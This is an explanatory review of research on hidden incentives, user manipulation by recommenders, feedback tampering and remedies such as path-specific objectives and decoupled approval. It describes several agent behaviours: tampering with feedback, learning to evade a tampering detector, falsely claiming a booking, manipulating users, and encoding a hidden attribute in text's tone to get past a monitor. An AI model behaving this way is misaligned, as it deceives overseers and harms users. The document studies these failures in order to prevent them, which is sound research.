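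If a user type starts with an interest of 0.32 in each of the ten topics, 100 recommendations of the same topic raise its interest in that topic to about 0.56, so the click rate rises from 32% to about 56%. Spreading the 100 recommendations evenly over the ten topics would leave every interest at about 0.32.

The network learns by gradient descent to predict clicks. Each update treats the current user's interests as fixed, so gradient descent alone does not reward the network for making users more predictable later. But the simulation also uses population-based training, in which twenty networks run side by side, each with its own copy of the users. Every ten steps, copies of the most accurate networks replace the least accurate ones. A network whose users have become easier to predict is therefore less likely to be replaced.

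Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning method doesn't respond to it. In their 20 trials, population-based training revealed the hidden incentive. Accuracy rose faster than without population-based training, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in networks that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker networks couldn't exploit the incentive.

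Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, on the grounds that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score that decides which networks survive, by calculating it with substitute interests. They tried three substitutes:

- the interests users would have had if a simulated recommender had picked articles at random (the policy baseline)
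- interests that follow a simple rule, under which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step (the state baseline)
- the users' interests at the start (the fixed baseline)

Across 100 random seeds, all three defaults slowed the drift in interests, and the random default slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training.

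Loyalty changed about as quickly as before, as Farquhar and colleagues intended. The recommender can therefore gain by attracting predictable users and losing the rest. In Krueger and colleagues' runs, a single user type typically dominated the service after a few hundred steps. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designers decide counts as delicate, since the objective doesn't define it.

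### Influence without an incentive

The users' interests drifted under all three baselines, even when the recommender picked every article at random. Under the update rule, random recommendations gradually pull people towards equal interest in everything, while an accurate recommender strengthens their existing interests, whether or not it gains from that drift.

This is consistent with the proof that the path-specific objective removes any control incentive on the delicate state, because the proof concerns the diagram used for scoring, which has no arrow from recommendations to interests. In the simulated world, recommendations still change interests. If a network recommends one topic 100 times to the evenly interested user, the real click rate rises to 56%. With the fixed baseline, the network is still scored as if the rate were 32%, so it gains nothing from the change in the user's interests.

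The objective is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. The recommender simulation is set up so that its users fail this condition. Farquhar and colleagues explain stability using the distinction between safety and security in computing. Making people type "delete" before they erase a project prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password prevents both. A path-specific objective suits systems that are safe but not secure, because it removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the delicate state but doesn't prevent accidental damage.

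Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the content that is most interesting to a user, given their present views, would also radicalise them. A recommender rewarded for interesting content will then reliably radicalise the user as a side effect, even though it has no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues leave this problem to future work and regard stability as a matter of degree that researchers have to establish case by case.

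The experiment measures how far users' interests moved, but not whether the users were worse off. Discovering a love of physics would also count as drift. Farquhar and colleagues couldn't calculate a corrected score like the one for pushing, because they didn't know which preferences would be desirable.

### Moving the recommenders around

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, context swapping. Each network moves to a different copy of the users at every step, so if it makes some users more predictable, another network benefits.

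Context swapping worked well in a simple test based on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent can defect or cooperate, and cooperating lowers its reward by ½ now but raises it by 1 in the next round. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and ordinary training produced this result. With population-based training, many agents learned to cooperate, which was a failure because they were pursuing later rewards that their designers meant them to ignore. Context swapping gave the later reward to the next agent to arrive, and cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a small population with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

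In the recommender simulation, Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping had no significant effect on drift when combined with population-based training. They thought it was unsuited to this task because the copies of the users diverge, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another.

In Farquhar and colleagues' longer series of runs, swapping slowed learning at first, so recommendations were less accurate and users' interests drifted less. If the experiment had stopped then, the method would have appeared to work. But exposure to many groups of users also kept each network from fitting one group too closely. Its accuracy eventually improved, so it showed people their favourite topics more consistently, and their interests ended up drifting more.

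### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, studied agents that can corrupt their feedback. Their method separates the action the agent takes from the action people judge, and it does not use a fixed default policy.

The feedback is a supervisor's approval of an action, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent can therefore be short-sighted and simply choose the action with the highest expected approval. At each step, the policy-gradient version of the algorithm does the following:

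1. It draws an action $a$ from the current policy, and separately draws a query $k$ from the same policy.
2. The agent carries out $a$, which may corrupt the feedback channel.
3. The supervisor gives approval for $k$, and the agent receives it through the possibly corrupted channel.
4. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to the approval received, and ignores $a$.

Suppose useful work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. If the agent gets feedback on the action it took, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, picking work or tampering with equal probability each time. Tampering then adds 5 on average to the feedback on both options, so work scores 6 and tampering scores 5, and training favours work.

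The general argument is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval for $k$ in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the amount that the state after the action adds to the feedback. Because $a$ and $k$ are independent given the current policy, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1. This leaves the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted feedback.

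A version based on Q-learning needs an extra correction because the policy changes during training. Suppose the agent tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. Queries about work average 10 points in the first half and 2 in the second, while queries about tampering average 9 and 1, so work always gets 1 point more. But most queries about tampering come in the first half, when feedback is inflated, so over the whole of training tampering averages $0.9\times9+0.1\times1=8.2$ and work averages only $0.1\times10+0.9\times2=2.8$.

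The correction gives rare queries larger updates, so that both halves count equally. In a small two-action test, the corrected algorithm favoured the right action at least 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and a version using feedback on the action taken did so in none. Krueger and colleagues found a similar problem in their prisoner's dilemma, where short-sighted Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs because an agent's current and previous actions tend to match.

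### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes each feedback value, so an agent can change its feedback by moving a block. The task is to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door and collect a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

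| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
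| Ordinary rewards, through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The policy-gradient version tampered no more often than an agent whose rewards could not be corrupted. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is probably a fair estimate of how often an agent tampers by accident.

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval, which cut tampering from 78% to between 18% and 26%. Agents trained this way didn't go looking for blocks, but they used any they came across while collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. It would account for more of the improvement in a task where the normal route offers more chances to tamper.

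The detector caught every tampering episode of an ordinary agent that it hadn't been trained on. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

These results are averages over only two seeds, though the tampering rates of the approval agents varied by less than 3 percentage points. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards, rather than from people. The agents took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could judge one by one. Human supervisors would also find it harder to assess an action that never happened, because they would have to imagine its consequences.

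### When influence changes the verdict

The proof assumes that corruption shifts the feedback for every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. It does not hold for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about the same action.

People's preferences can easily produce this failure. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob naturally rates conspiracy theories at −100 and doing nothing at 10, but after being influenced he rates the two at 100 and −100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories, and so influences him, with probability $p$, then asks him to rate a separately drawn action. His average rating is $200p-100$ for showing conspiracy theories and $10-110p$ for doing nothing. Showing them gets the higher rating whenever $p$ is above about 35%.

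Decoupled approval therefore pushes a system that starts below 35% towards leaving Bob alone, and one that starts above 35% towards converting him. Asking Bob about the action just taken would favour conversion from any starting point, since he would rate conspiracy theories at 100 after seeing them. So decoupling helps only if the system already behaves fairly well, which fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that a weaker guarantee may hold when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

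A fixed default of doing nothing would give the same answer for every $p$, because the ratings would always come from natural Bob. Farquhar and colleagues class decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the default is the current policy, sampled a second time. The people who give the feedback change as that policy changes. Decoupling removes the advantage of one action over another within a single step, but it doesn't restore the opinions people held before the agent arrived. It does let designers use real feedback instead of simulating a history that never happened.

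### Language models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on user feedback with a counterfactual reward function, a path-specific objective or decoupled approval. Williams and Carroll, whose models learned to manipulate simulated users, tried other remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data made little difference, even at 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but it sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In one task, where a booking tool fails, the model stopped falsely claiming that it had made the booking and began to talk users out of their trips. Williams and Carroll didn't test path-specific objectives or similar proposals, but they doubt these would be enough without unrealistic assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes most attempts to train models not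 to manipulate as having mixed success.

The closest experiment is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). A language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training on both steps taught the model to encode the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. Training each step only on its own immediate reward prevented this.

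The researchers then scored each summary by letting a frozen model make the loan decision from it. They describe this as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The hidden messages returned because the frozen model also responded to the tone. Decoupled approval uses feedback on an action that wasn't taken, whereas the frozen model here read the same text it was helping to score. Freezing part of a system protects the feedback only if the agent's actual output can't affect the score through that part.

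*RLHS* (2025) separates feedback from the user's guess about what will happen. It simulates the result of following a chatbot's advice, such as whether a recommended product meets the buyer's needs, and collects feedback afterwards. A chatbot then gains less by raising false hopes, but it can still gain by changing what the buyer wants. *MONA* also warns that feedback based on outcomes can reward harmful multi-step plans.

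*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a weakness in standard training on human preferences that decoupled approval would probably share. In standard training, people compare answers that the model itself wrote. If its better answers also tend to mention a certain brand, people will prefer them for their quality, and training will reinforce the brand mentions too, even though nobody's opinion has changed and no feedback is corrupt. Decoupled approval also draws its queries from the current model, so the same bias could enter through the choice of what people judge.

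With a chatbot, the user would also have to read a reply to rate it, so a query can influence the user as much as an answer can. Someone else could rate the unsent reply, but the feedback would then not come from the person the chatbot is meant to satisfy.
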